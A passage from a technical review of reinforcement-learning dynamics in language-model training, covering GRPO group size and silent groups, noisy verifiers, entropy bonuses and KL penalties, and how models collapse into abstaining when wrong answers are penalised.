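These averages also give the length of a plateau. With an infinitely large group, p rises from 0.1% to 50% in 63 units of time, as in the earlier calculation. With groups of 64 this takes about 140 units, and with groups of eight about 390. Groups of 64 therefore need fewer than half as many steps as groups of eight, but about three times as many answers.

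Bay and Yearick checked the silent-group formula on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that the language model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. Applied to each problem's measured success rate, the formula predicts that 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 are silent. When they drew groups of eight directly from the logged answers, 43% were silent. A close match is expected because both figures for groups of eight come from the same logged answers.

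The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, and Bay and Yearick treat both kinds as silent at every group size. But a problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so some of the 4.0% may be problems on which a rare success could start learning.

Another simulation covered training on 6,000 prompts, each with its own logit and a starting success rate drawn from Big-Math. With groups of eight, the silent fraction followed the formula almost exactly over 150 steps. Among the hardest quarter of prompts, the average success rate reached 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. A third method, DAPO, which replaces silent groups by sampling more, learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation confirms the arithmetic but cannot show how prompts affect one another in a shared network.

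The silent fraction rose towards 100% during this successful run because more and more groups were entirely correct. It would also be high in a run stuck on wrong answers, so a useful log would count all-correct and all-wrong groups separately.

### Drift among equally good answers

Small groups can also reduce the variety of a policy's correct answers. Even if two answers to a prompt both earn a reward of 1, one may appear more often in a group by chance.

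The Wright–Fisher model is a standard model of this kind of chance in population genetics. Each member of a new generation copies a randomly chosen member of the previous one. If a variant has share x in a population of N, its expected share in the next generation is still x, but its actual share has variance x(1 − x)/N. Nothing pulls the share back to its old value, and it stops changing only at 0 or 1, so one variant eventually takes over the whole population. The probability that a given variant does so equals its initial share. Starting from an even split between two variants, one takes over after about 1.4N generations on average, or about 11 for a population of eight and 89 for a population of 64.

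Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, apply the same mathematics to training, with sampled answers in place of the population. For two equally rewarded answers that together have all the probability, their equation reduces to

dx = √(x(1 − x)/B) dW,

where B is the batch size and dW a small random kick. Larger batches shrink the fluctuations as 1/√B, so the drift takes longer, but nothing in the equation restores the lost variety. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that GRPO preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers on average and loses diversity through noise.

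A softmax policy trained with GRPO differs from the Wright–Fisher model in two ways. First, a group in which every answer is correct does not change the policy, so the drift slows as the policy approaches perfect accuracy and may stop before the policy settles on one answer. Second, the noise shrinks faster as an answer becomes rare. For a rare answer with probability p, the variance of the change in p is proportional to p³ under plain policy gradient, compared with p in the Wright–Fisher model. An answer can become extremely unlikely, but its probability does not reach zero.

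### From drift to a single winner

In their analysis in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) find that the more common of two correct answers gains on the other on average, beyond any random drift. It appears more often, so training raises its logit more often. Rad and colleagues likewise predict that the correct answer with the highest starting probability eventually takes over.

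The two accounts disagree because they use different update rules. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model updates made directly to the probabilities, as in the natural policy gradient, so the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers stays the same on average. Under plain policy gradient, each correct answer's logit rises in proportion to its probability, so the ratio of the more likely answer's probability to the less likely one's grows.

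With small steps, 1/eᶻ falls on average by the same amount for every correct answer. Suppose eᶻ starts at 2 for one correct answer and 1 for another, so the first is twice as likely. By the time eᶻ for the first has risen to 20, its reciprocal has fallen by 0.45, from 0.5 to 0.05. The second's reciprocal has also fallen by 0.45, from 1 to 0.55, so its eᶻ is about 1.8. The first answer is now 11 times as likely as the second, although both always earned the same reward.

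Lochab and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 possible answers, three of them correct. They trained for 300 steps from three starting points, with five seeds each. When the three correct answers began equally likely, one of them came to dominate in every run. The first answer dominated in three runs, and each of the other two in one. The dominant answer gained its early lead by chance, and training then amplified that lead.

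When the correct answers began with relative shares of 41%, 32% and 27%, the most common one won all five runs. Under neutral drift, that would happen about 1% of the time (0.41⁵), so the result strongly favors amplification in this model. At the end, the entropy among correct answers was still 32% of its maximum, so the winner had not taken the whole share. With a more uneven start of 57%, 29% and 14%, the final entropy was 16% of its maximum.

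Larger groups make it less likely that chance creates a lead, but they do not remove a lead the policy already has. Lochab and colleagues instead changed GRPO to give rarer correct answers a larger share of the credit. They tested this on three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using groups of eight and 64 prompts per batch. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts rose by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points on average over five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy on a single attempt fell by 2 points for the smallest model and barely changed for the other two. This suggests that GRPO had been discarding useful alternatives, although the experiment did not vary the group size.

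Lochab and colleagues call the loss of a correct answer irreversible once its probability is far below 1/G, because a group then seldom contains it. Like a rare success, it can still appear, but if all the other answers in its group are also correct, it has zero advantage and the update does not reinforce it. The policy then has no more reward to gain on the prompt, so it is neither on a plateau nor in a trap. The lost answers matter if conditions change and the surviving answer stops working.

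### When the verifier makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the verifier, the program or model that marks answers, is always right. Rad and colleagues let it make random errors and ask whether these slow learning down or reverse it. Their measure of verifier quality is

J = TPR − FPR,

where TPR is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0.

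The sign of J determines the direction of the average update. GRPO's updates depend only on the verifier's marks, and the verifier accepts correct answers at a rate that exceeds its rate for wrong answers by J. The average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones is therefore J times the advantage of accepted answers over rejected ones, and this second advantage is never negative. On average, the probability of a correct answer rises if J is positive, while wrong answers come to dominate if J is negative. At J = 0, the average update is zero and only sampling noise moves the policy. This holds at every group size, so sampling more answers cannot make up for a verifier with J at or below zero.

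According to Rad and colleagues, when J is positive, noise changes the speed of learning but not its end point. Suppose a verifier accepts 70% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones, so J = 0.3. With very large groups, raising the share of correct programs from 1% to 50% takes about 180 units of time, compared with 20 for a perfect verifier. A run with a fixed budget could easily end before the share has risen much.

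The silent fraction would not reveal this problem. At 1% correct, this verifier accepts about 40% of all programs, so fewer than 2% of groups of eight are silent. The rest produce updates, but most of these reward wrong programs that passed by luck.

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs. They corrupted the rewards at chosen rates and trained for two passes through the data. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, which supports the threshold for random errors. Real verifiers also make systematic errors, such as always accepting one particular wrong program. That program then earns the same reward as the correct ones and can displace them if it starts out more common, even though J is positive on average.

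### Silent groups in training runs

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) measures the silent fraction in real training runs and calls it the Advantage Collapse Rate. Its 245 configurations combine five model sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes from 2 to 8. The average rate over the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy on a mathematics benchmark. The fitted line predicts 48% accuracy when 10% of groups are silent early on and 31% when 70% are.

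This makes the silent fraction a useful early warning, but the correlation does not show that silent groups cause poor results. A weak model more often gets every answer in a group wrong, which raises its silent fraction, and it would probably finish with lower accuracy anyway. In the study's main runs with groups of eight, the silent fraction was 45% for the smallest model and 28% for the largest.

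Separate tests changed the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the silent fraction from 30% to 5%, but final accuracy fell from 66% to 54%. The extra variety made silent groups rarer without making the updates more useful.

The tests of group size show a gain only at the smallest sizes.

| Group size | Silent early in training | Final accuracy |
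|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 52% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 34% | 58.7% |
| 4 | 15% | 59.0% |
| 5 | 28% | 59.6% |
| 6 | 19% | 58.0% |
| 7 | 22% | 57.0% |
| 8 | 15% | 59.0% |

If every problem had a 40% success rate, the formula would give 52% silent groups at G = 2 and 16% at G = 4, close to the measured values. At G = 8 it would give 2%, far below the measured 15%. The success rates probably varied, with some problems nearly always answered right or nearly always answered wrong, and for those problems a few more answers make little difference.

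The comparison did not equalize sampling across group sizes. The standard set-up used a fixed number of prompts per step, 500 steps and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. If the tests of group size kept these settings, groups of eight used four times as many answers as groups of two and more than twice as many as groups of three, which reached almost the same accuracy as groups of eight. With an equal sampling budget, larger groups would probably look worse on problems of this difficulty. The test provides little evidence about rare successes, because at a 0.1% success rate, groups of all seven sizes would contain no successful answer at least 99% of the time.

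The study also tested a remedy that adds invented rewards to silent groups when computing the mean and standard deviation. Answers in an all-wrong group then get negative advantages, which make them less likely, and answers in an all-right group get positive ones. With group size and training steps unchanged, accuracy rose by 4 to 6 percentage points on average. This gain is better evidence than the correlation for the claim that silent groups waste some opportunity to learn.

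This method is less promising as a way out of a degenerate mode. In the single-logit model, it raises v by at most p times the learning rate after an all-wrong group, while ordinary GRPO with groups of eight already raises v by an average of p√7 times the learning rate. The invented rewards would therefore speed up escape by no more than 38% when successes are rare. In all-right groups, they keep reinforcing correct answers after ordinary GRPO would have stopped, which could further reduce variety.

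In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from larger groups. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to do small tasks on web pages, such as clicking, typing and selecting items. Before reinforcement learning, the model completed 49.1% of 55 test episodes. Groups of 16 and 32 gave no credible improvement over this baseline. In a larger test of 275 episodes, one configuration with groups of 16 was statistically equivalent to the baseline to within five percentage points.

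At a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, group size appeared to matter more. Performance dipped and then recovered to about the baseline with groups of 8, but fell to 0% with groups of 16. Gan and colleagues attribute this to a larger effective step. But their algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, so doubling the group from 8 to 16 should raise the average push by only 7%. A larger effect would need another cause, such as more optimizer steps per round.

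Chance could also explain the difference. At a slightly higher learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, groups of eight ended at 0% in one case and 32.7% in another, so a single collapse with groups of 16 is weak evidence for an effect of group size. The comparison at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ kept the learning rate and its schedule the same, but Gan and colleagues do not report matching the total number of answers.

The tasks limited how much any group size could help. The model did better when it always chose its most likely action (49%) than when it sampled (32–38%), so sampling seldom produced anything better to reinforce. On ten other tasks where sampling did better, the same training method raised success from 20% to as much as 42%.

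### When a larger group helps a policy escape

A larger group shortens a plateau, measured in steps, when p is below about 1/G and the extra answers are added to the existing ones. The benefit is less clear if the total number of answers is fixed. Suppose each step uses 512 answers, either as 64 groups of eight or as eight groups of 64, and all the prompts share one logit and have the same small p. With groups of 64, the average push and its random scatter are both three times as large. The ratio of push to scatter is therefore the same in both cases, √(512p), which is the square root of the expected number of successes. The larger groups act like a learning rate three times as high.

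When G changes at a fixed learning rate, this effect can look like a benefit of group size. Tuning the learning rate separately for each group size would avoid the problem. Optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each update by the recent size of the gradient, cancel part of the difference.

In a trap, a larger group can make escape less likely. In the abstention example, suppose the model gets 45% of its attempts right and p, now the probability of attempting an answer, is so low that no group contains more than one attempt. A right attempt raises v and a wrong one lowers it by the same amount, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the rewards' sizes. This amount is larger in smaller groups. At a learning rate of 1 and one group per step, p rises tenfold only if right attempts outnumber wrong ones by 7 with groups of eight, or by 19 with groups of 64. The chances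 of ever reaching those leads are about 25% and 2%.

Once p is well above 1/G, extra answers mainly reduce noise. At a 50% success rate, groups of eight already produce 93% of the push that large groups do. Reducing noise can keep a good policy from drifting into a worse mode, and it slows the random loss of variety among correct answers.

Group size does not change the direction of learning if the verifier accepts wrong answers at least as often as right ones. It also cannot help if the run is too short to sample a correct answer. If p is one in a million, a run of 500 steps with 512 answers per step has only a 23% chance of sampling at least one correct answer, however the answers are grouped.

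## Entropy bonuses and KL penalties: theory and measurements

An entropy bonus rewards varied choices, and a KL penalty discourages moving away from a reference policy. The gradients of both terms shrink close to a degenerate mode, for the same reason that the reward gradient does, even though both terms seem well suited to keeping a policy out of such a mode.

### An entropy bonus near a degenerate mode

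In the two-mode model, the entropy is H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p). Since v moves p at the rate p(1 − p), a bonus of weight τ changes the update to

average change in v ∝ p(1 − p)[Δ + τ ln((1 − p)/p)].

For small p, the push from the bonus is about τp ln(1/p), which shrinks as p falls because the factor p shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows. When p drops from 1% to 0.01%, the push from the bonus becomes 50 times weaker and the push from the reward 100 times weaker. On a plateau with Δ = 0.3, a bonus of weight τ = 0.01 speeds up learning by only 15% at p = 1% and 31% at p = 0.01%.

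Now suppose that working earns less than abstaining by an amount D. The bonus and the reward balance when ln((1 − p)/p) = D/τ, so the policy settles at a probability of about

exp(−D/τ).

With D = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, this is about 0.00005, or one working answer in 22,000. At a learning rate of 0.1, a policy that starts at 50% needs more than two million steps to fall that far. An ordinary run would end before then, with the probability still falling despite the bonus.

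A larger bonus can do more. In the earlier practice example, working earns 0.1 less than abstaining at first but more once p exceeds 25%. The table shows how a bonus changes the trap this creates.

| Weight of the bonus | Where a trapped policy settles | Edge of the trap |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | keeps falling towards 0 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 22% |
| 0.02 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 0.03 | no trap | no trap |

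The trap disappears at a bonus weight of about 0.028. Average training then leads to working from any starting point, but a long plateau remains. With a weight of 0.03 and a learning rate of 0.1, raising p from 1% to 50% takes more than 60,000 steps, because the bonus barely outweighs the loss of reward near p = 8%.

### Why faster convergence in theory is compatible with a weak push

This weakness seems to conflict with a theorem in the 2020 paper by Mei and colleagues, who proved that an entropy bonus makes softmax policy gradient converge faster under exact gradients. Without a bonus, and with a learning rate of at most 1, the shortfall in reward after t steps is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best two actions. With a bonus, the shortfall shrinks exponentially, at least as fast as a constant times

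exp(−2τηct),

where η is the learning rate and c is the lowest probability that any action has during training. The shortfall here counts the bonus as well as the reward.

The conflict is resolved by the constant c, which can be very small. In the proof, each step moves the logits closer to their final values by a fraction of at least τη times the smallest action probability, so the bound still contains the fading factor p. This factor also limits c, which cannot exceed the final probability of the worse action. For a gap of 0.1 and τ = 0.01, that probability is 0.00005. At a learning rate of 0.1, the exponential then takes about 11 million steps to fall by a factor of e. Exponential convergence is eventually faster than 1/t, but this can take far more steps than any practical run.

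Raising τ, the weight on the entropy bonus, speeds up convergence but moves the final policy further from the optimal one. The policy converges to probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is each action's reward, so with τ = 0.1 and two actions whose rewards differ by 0.1, it chooses the better action only 73% of the time. Mei and colleagues suggest training with the bonus first and then switching it off. Their bound on the length of the first stage grows as e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1 and 2.7 × 10^43 for τ = 0.01.

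The theorem also assumes fixed rewards. In a trap, the better mode currently gets less reward than the degenerate one, so training converges to a policy that gives the better mode an exponentially small probability, and faster convergence would only produce that policy sooner.

### The direction of the KL penalty matters

Che and colleagues showed that the usual KL penalty fades in the same way. Let R be any term that someone adds to the objective, and let p be the probability of the action that is disappearing. By the chain rule,

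∂R/∂v = p(1 − p) ∂R/∂p,

so the push from R vanishes as p goes to zero whenever p ∂R/∂p does. For the entropy bonus, ∂R/∂p is −v. For the usual penalty, KL(π‖π₀), it is v − v₀, where π is the current policy, π₀ the reference and v₀ the reference's logit. Both grow only as fast as ln(1/p), which is too slow to make up for the factor p.

The reversed penalty, KL(π₀‖π), has slope (p − p₀)/(p(1 − p)), where p₀ is the action's probability under the reference policy. The factor p(1 − p) cancels and leaves p − p₀, so as p goes to zero, the pull back towards the reference approaches a constant, p₀ times the penalty's weight.

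The two penalties can give very different results. Suppose the reference policy works half the time, the penalty has weight 0.01, and working currently earns 0.1 less reward than abstaining. The usual KL penalty lets p, the probability of working, fall to about 0.005%, while the reversed one keeps it at about 5%.

The two penalties also differ in how strongly they penalise abandoning a mode. If the reference works 88% of the time, a policy that never works has a usual KL of only ln(1/0.12), or 2.1. At a weight of 0.01, giving up work altogether therefore reduces the reward by 0.021. Under the reversed penalty, the reduction is infinite. Che and colleagues also warn against modelling the usual penalty as a penalty on how far the parameters have moved. A penalty on distance does not fade near p = 0, so the simplified model understates the likelihood of collapse.

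Minimizing the reversed penalty is equivalent to supervised training on answers sampled from the reference, so it avoids the factor p. But it can only restore behavior the reference already had. If the reference works in one answer in 1,000, the reversed penalty in the same example holds p at only about 0.01%.

Che and colleagues measured the gradients of the reward and the usual KL penalty in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that had collapsed into abstention. On a fixed batch of prompts, the reward gradient had length zero and the KL gradient had length below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a paired run that had not collapsed, the reward gradient had length 108. The zero probably means that the model abstained in every sampled answer, since the gradient over all possible answers would be tiny but not zero. The near-zero KL gradient matches the derivation.

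### How entropy falls during training

For a language model, engineers usually log the average entropy of the next token (a word or part of a word) over sampled answers. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked this average while training 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

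They explained the fall with a covariance law, adapting a derivation by Liu. For a small update at one choice of token,

change in H ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a)),

where Δz(a) is the change in the logit of token a, and the covariance weights each token by its probability. Entropy falls when the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones. Under the natural policy gradient, each logit changes in proportion to the token's advantage, so entropy falls when likely tokens also have high advantages. Plain policy gradient multiplies the advantage by the token's probability.

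With two options, the law reduces to −p(1 − p)v times the change in v, which matches the slope of the entropy. It also implies that when a policy leaves a degenerate mode by making a rare option more likely, its entropy must rise until p reaches 50%. Rising entropy during an escape may therefore be a consequence of the escape rather than its cause.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested the law on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics with six algorithms. It compared successive checkpoints in the 11 runs that did not fail. The law predicted the direction of 42 of 44 entropy changes, with a typical error of 13% in their size. This strongly supports the formula, even over long stretches of training. But the prediction used the measured changes in the logits, so the test does not show why the logits changed. Cui and colleagues had tested that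 question by computing the covariance from advantages. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this covariance rose and fell with the rate of entropy loss.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, training the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only some of its sampled tokens. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they dropped every token with a negative advantage, and at 0.88 when they dropped every token with a positive advantage. Reinforcing tokens the policy already favors lowers entropy, while penalizing them spreads probability to other tokens.

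### Ways of keeping entropy high

A plain entropy bonus is hard to tune. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than other settings. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilized entropy, but accuracy fell. These weights apply to an average over tokens, so they are not comparable with τ in the two-mode model.

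Another approach is to raise the upper clipping limit. PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of answers. They stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction, usually 20%, since the model generated the batch. A token at 1% can therefore rise only to about 1.2% before its gradient is cut off, while a token at 90% can never reach the limit. Because the limit mostly restrains rare tokens, Clip-Higher raises it to 28% so that their probabilities can rise further before clipping.

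The lower limit has the opposite effect because it stops training from suppressing rare tokens too quickly. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell when they loosened this limit and rose when they tightened it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern in both theory and experiments.

Cui and colleagues targeted the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. In one model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method removes the gradient from a random selection of high-covariance tokens, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. On seven mathematics benchmarks, KL-Cov reached an average accuracy of 40.6% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.6% for plain GRPO and 38.8% for Clip-Higher. With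 a 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 52.2%, 45.8% and 47.2%, respectively.

Jin and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found almost no gain in single-attempt accuracy. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Final entropy | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
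| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Random clipping | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |

The adaptive bonus switches on only when entropy falls below a target, which avoids the entropy explosion that a fixed weight can cause. Random clipping removes the gradient from a few randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages. It does about as well as Clip-Cov when scored on one attempt, so choosing tokens by covariance may matter less than weakening positive updates in general.

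Final entropy varies 30-fold across the table, but accuracy on one attempt varies by at most two percentage points. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts is 2 to 5 points higher with the interventions, which suggests that they preserve some alternative solutions. GRPO with a single update per batch instead of four also reached 74.4% on this measure, without any special method.

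### Low entropy as a symptom and as a cause

Discussions of entropy often treat three different claims as one: low entropy accompanies collapse, low entropy causes collapse, and raising entropy lets a collapsed policy escape.

Low entropy accompanies both collapse onto a single answer and success. In the two-mode model, entropy is 0.06 whether the policy succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. Cui and colleagues found that accuracy R closely followed the curve R = −a exp(H) + b, where H is entropy and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. They concluded that the model uses up entropy to improve its performance, which peaks when the entropy runs out. However, a model that learns to answer correctly also becomes more certain, so accuracy would rise as entropy fell even if low entropy never held learning back.

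Results from Yu and colleagues fit that reading. One of their algorithms drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 36% to 71%. But the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 94.8% to 89.6%. They also found that failed answers usually had higher token entropy than successful ones, even on the same questions. Part of the entropy that training removes is therefore uncertainty in wrong answers.

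A policy can also collapse without low entropy, for example by abstaining in many wordings, and entropy rises in some collapsed language-model agents. Average token entropy measures how varied the policy's text is, which may have little to do with the probability of the better mode.

Interventions on entropy give mixed evidence about whether low entropy causes poor results. The gains with the 32-billion-parameter model support a causal role, but the nearly equal single-attempt accuracies in Jin and colleagues' comparison count against a strong one. Cui and colleagues also saw no relationship between the level of entropy they imposed and performance. Every intervention also changes which tokens the model learns from, so even a clear gain might not come from entropy.

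Protecting entropy does not reliably prevent collapse either. In the run that Yu and colleagues excluded from their test of the covariance law, a model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy within 400 steps. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required form. Most groups then gave no learning signal, and few tokens met the condition for Clip-Cov to act, so neither the reward nor Clip-Cov helped the model recover. A single run with one seed shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

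### Raising entropy on problems the model never solves

Most of these experiments began with a model that could already solve many of its training problems, so they test whether higher entropy prevents a loss. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested whether higher entropy helps a policy that starts out stuck. They collected problems that the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct almost never solved, even with up to 128 attempts and very long answers. With plain reinforcement learning, the model eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them.

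Adding an entropy bonus together with a KL penalty left the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts close to that of plain training. Entropy rose sharply early on and stayed high. Raising the upper clipping limit also increased entropy without making more problems solvable. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the rare correct answers, arguing that one update on such an answer raises entropy by taking probability from the usual tokens but is too small to teach the new answer.

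Long answers add to the difficulty. Suppose a solution needs one unusual choice of method followed by 2,000 ordinary tokens, each with a 0.01% chance of a fatal slip. If a bonus doubles the chance of choosing the right method but raises the risk of a slip to 0.1% per token, the chance of avoiding a fatal slip in those 2,000 tokens falls from 82% to 14%, and the model is about a third as likely to solve the problem as before. Mei and colleagues make the related point about exploration that an entropy bonus does not depend on which actions the learner is still uncertain about.

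The experiment does not rule out other ways of using entropy. Entropy grew out of control in the runs with the bonus, and a method that held it at a moderate target might do better. The policy would still have to produce a correct answer before the reward could reinforce anything.

Qu and colleagues had more success when they directly made correct answers more likely. In their method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), the model is given the opening of a known solution to some training problems and continues from there. It trains on its own continuations and on the original problems without the opening. This raised the share of hard problems solved at least once in eight attempts by about 13% compared with mixing in easier problems, and the improvement carried over to problems without the opening. Mixing in easier problems gave faster early gains but a lower final share than training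 on the hard problems alone. Success is no longer rare when the model starts from the opening, so the reward gradient can reinforce it.

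## Experiments on models that learn to abstain or skip reasoning

Language models have fallen into low-effort modes both when training let them decline questions and when it let them answer without reasoning first. The experiments on declining questions are more informative about escape because Che and colleagues paired them with a mathematical model of how total abstention begins and ends.

### A penalty for wrong answers

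The scoring rule in their study gives +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues recommended this kind of scoring to discourage confident guessing. If an answer is right with probability q, answering earns on average

m = q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ,

which is positive when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4.5, a model should answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right. With λ = 1, the threshold is 50%.

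A model trained by policy gradient can instead learn to abstain on every question. In the models that Che and colleagues analyse, this happens only under three conditions. First, answering every question must lose reward on average. Second, all prompts must share a bounded readout, a small function that turns an internal confidence signal into the logit for answering. Third, abstaining must be an action that the model samples during training.

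The first condition is probably common. On a public benchmark with λ = 1, at least 33 of more than 36 leading models had negative scores in 2025. If the questions they declined were the ones they were least sure of, they would have scored even lower by answering everything.

The readout in the analysis is v = c₀ + cφ, where c₀ is the same for every prompt and φ is a confidence feature between 0 and 1. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model would get an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. With λ = 4.5, answering earns 0.45 on average on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one. Across all questions, answering loses an average of 1.475, so training lowers c₀, which also makes the model less likely to answer the easy questions.

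If each prompt had its own logit, the easy and hard questions would not interfere with each other. Under a KL penalty of weight β, each logit would settle at v₀ + m/β, where v₀ is its starting value. For small β, the policy would answer when m is positive and abstain when m is negative. In a simulation with separate logits, the policy answered 25.9% of questions, the same share as the ideal policy.

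### Reward rises as answers disappear

A short calculation gives the speed of the collapse. When abstention dominates, the probability of answering is about e^v. Ignore the term cφ, and let D be the average loss from answering a question. Then c₀ falls at the rate De^(c₀), so e^(−c₀) grows as Dt, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The average reward is therefore

−De^(c₀) ≈ −1/t.

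A harsher penalty increases the loss from each answer but also makes answers disappear sooner, and the two effects cancel. Che and colleagues prove that, with the full readout and under further conditions, the average loss lies between constant multiples of 1/(t log² t) and 1/t for most of the plateau.

A model that answers 88% of both kinds of question starts with an average reward of about −1.3. In the simulation, the reward rose to −0.007 by t = 100 and to −0.0005 by t = 1,000. The ideal policy would earn 0.074, but the reward curve looks like that of a successful run that has levelled off. Logging coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, would reveal the collapse into abstention at once. The KL penalty does little to prevent this collapse, because its gradient fades along with the reward's.

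### Why answering eventually returns

Answering hard questions loses more reward than answering easy ones gains, so training suppresses answers to hard questions more strongly by increasing the size of c, the readout's gain. In the two-group example, the average reward turns positive once the model answers easy questions more than 7.6 times as often as hard ones. The average update then starts to raise c₀ again.

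This takes a long time because the gain grows only with the logarithm of t. The time to escape therefore grows exponentially with the gain the model needs. In the simulation, each increase of 1 in the gain required about eight times as much total training. Since φ lies between 0 and 1, a gain of size M can make the model at most e^M times as likely to answer one question as another when both probabilities are small. With an unbounded confidence feature, a simulated policy recovered the ideal performance by about t = 10,000.

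The average reward of the bounded model crossed zero at about t = 11,500, or 115,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. From then on, sampling actions from the policy did better than always abstaining. A greedy policy, which always takes the more likely action, kept abstaining until its probability of answering some question exceeded 50%, which happened between t = 30,000 and t = 50,000. With the same penalty but a weaker or stronger confidence signal, the greedy policy was still abstaining on every question at t = 10 million.

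These simulations follow the exact average gradient, so they contain no sampling noise. Che and colleagues call the abstaining state metastable, but they also describe it as "a slow manifold, not a trap", which is more accurate. The average gradient leads the policy into near-total abstention and eventually out again, so the state is a plateau with no barrier to cross.

### How group normalization erases the penalty

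GRPO changes the rule that the model learns. When the probability p of answering is well below 1/G, the size of a lone answer's reward cancels out, as in the earlier calculation for a rare success, so a wrong answer has the same effect at λ = 4.5 as at λ = 1. The average push towards answering is

p(2q − 1)√(G − 1),

which is positive whenever q is above 50%. Consider a question that the model would get right 70% of the time. Answering it loses 0.65 on average when λ = 4.5, yet GRPO makes the answer more likely.

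When p is well above 1/G, groups contain several answers and the direction of the update again follows the designed penalty. For questions with q between 50% and 82%, the average update therefore raises p when it is low and lowers p when it is high. If each question had its own logit, p would settle at a value roughly proportional to 1/G, so the group size would strongly affect how often the model answers these questions.

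Resampling silent groups, as DAPO does, does not prevent the collapse. It makes each step larger on average, but it also samples more answers, and the average movement per sampled answer stays the same.

Some models trained with λ = 1, including those in Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *TIAR*, have learned to abstain without refusing everything. At λ = 1, there is no larger penalty for normalization to cancel. Che and colleagues add that the training data in such studies may favor answering every question, in which case the first condition for collapse would not hold. *TIAR* reports a different side effect of normalization, in which a positive reward for abstaining on hard questions raises the group mean and so reduces the advantage of rare correct answers. Using this reward directly in GRPO lowered accuracy by 0.76% compared with the fixed rule.

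### Questions silenced while still solvable

Che and colleagues first trained only a four-parameter readout on top of a frozen language model, using stored, already graded answers, so they could compute the average updates exactly. Below p = 1/G, the updates did not depend on λ, as predicted. When they increased G from 64 to 256, the point where the behaviour changes moved by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. These tests confirm the formulas for the readout but do not show how a whole network behaves.

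For that, they trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions, with three seeds. The first token had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, and a refusal ended the response. This let them read the exact probability of answering from the model's output. When the model answered, it was right only 15–35% of the time on 80% of the training questions, and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%. The threshold for answering was 82%. Their algorithm used a baseline but did not divide by the standard deviation, so group normalization could not have caused a collapse.

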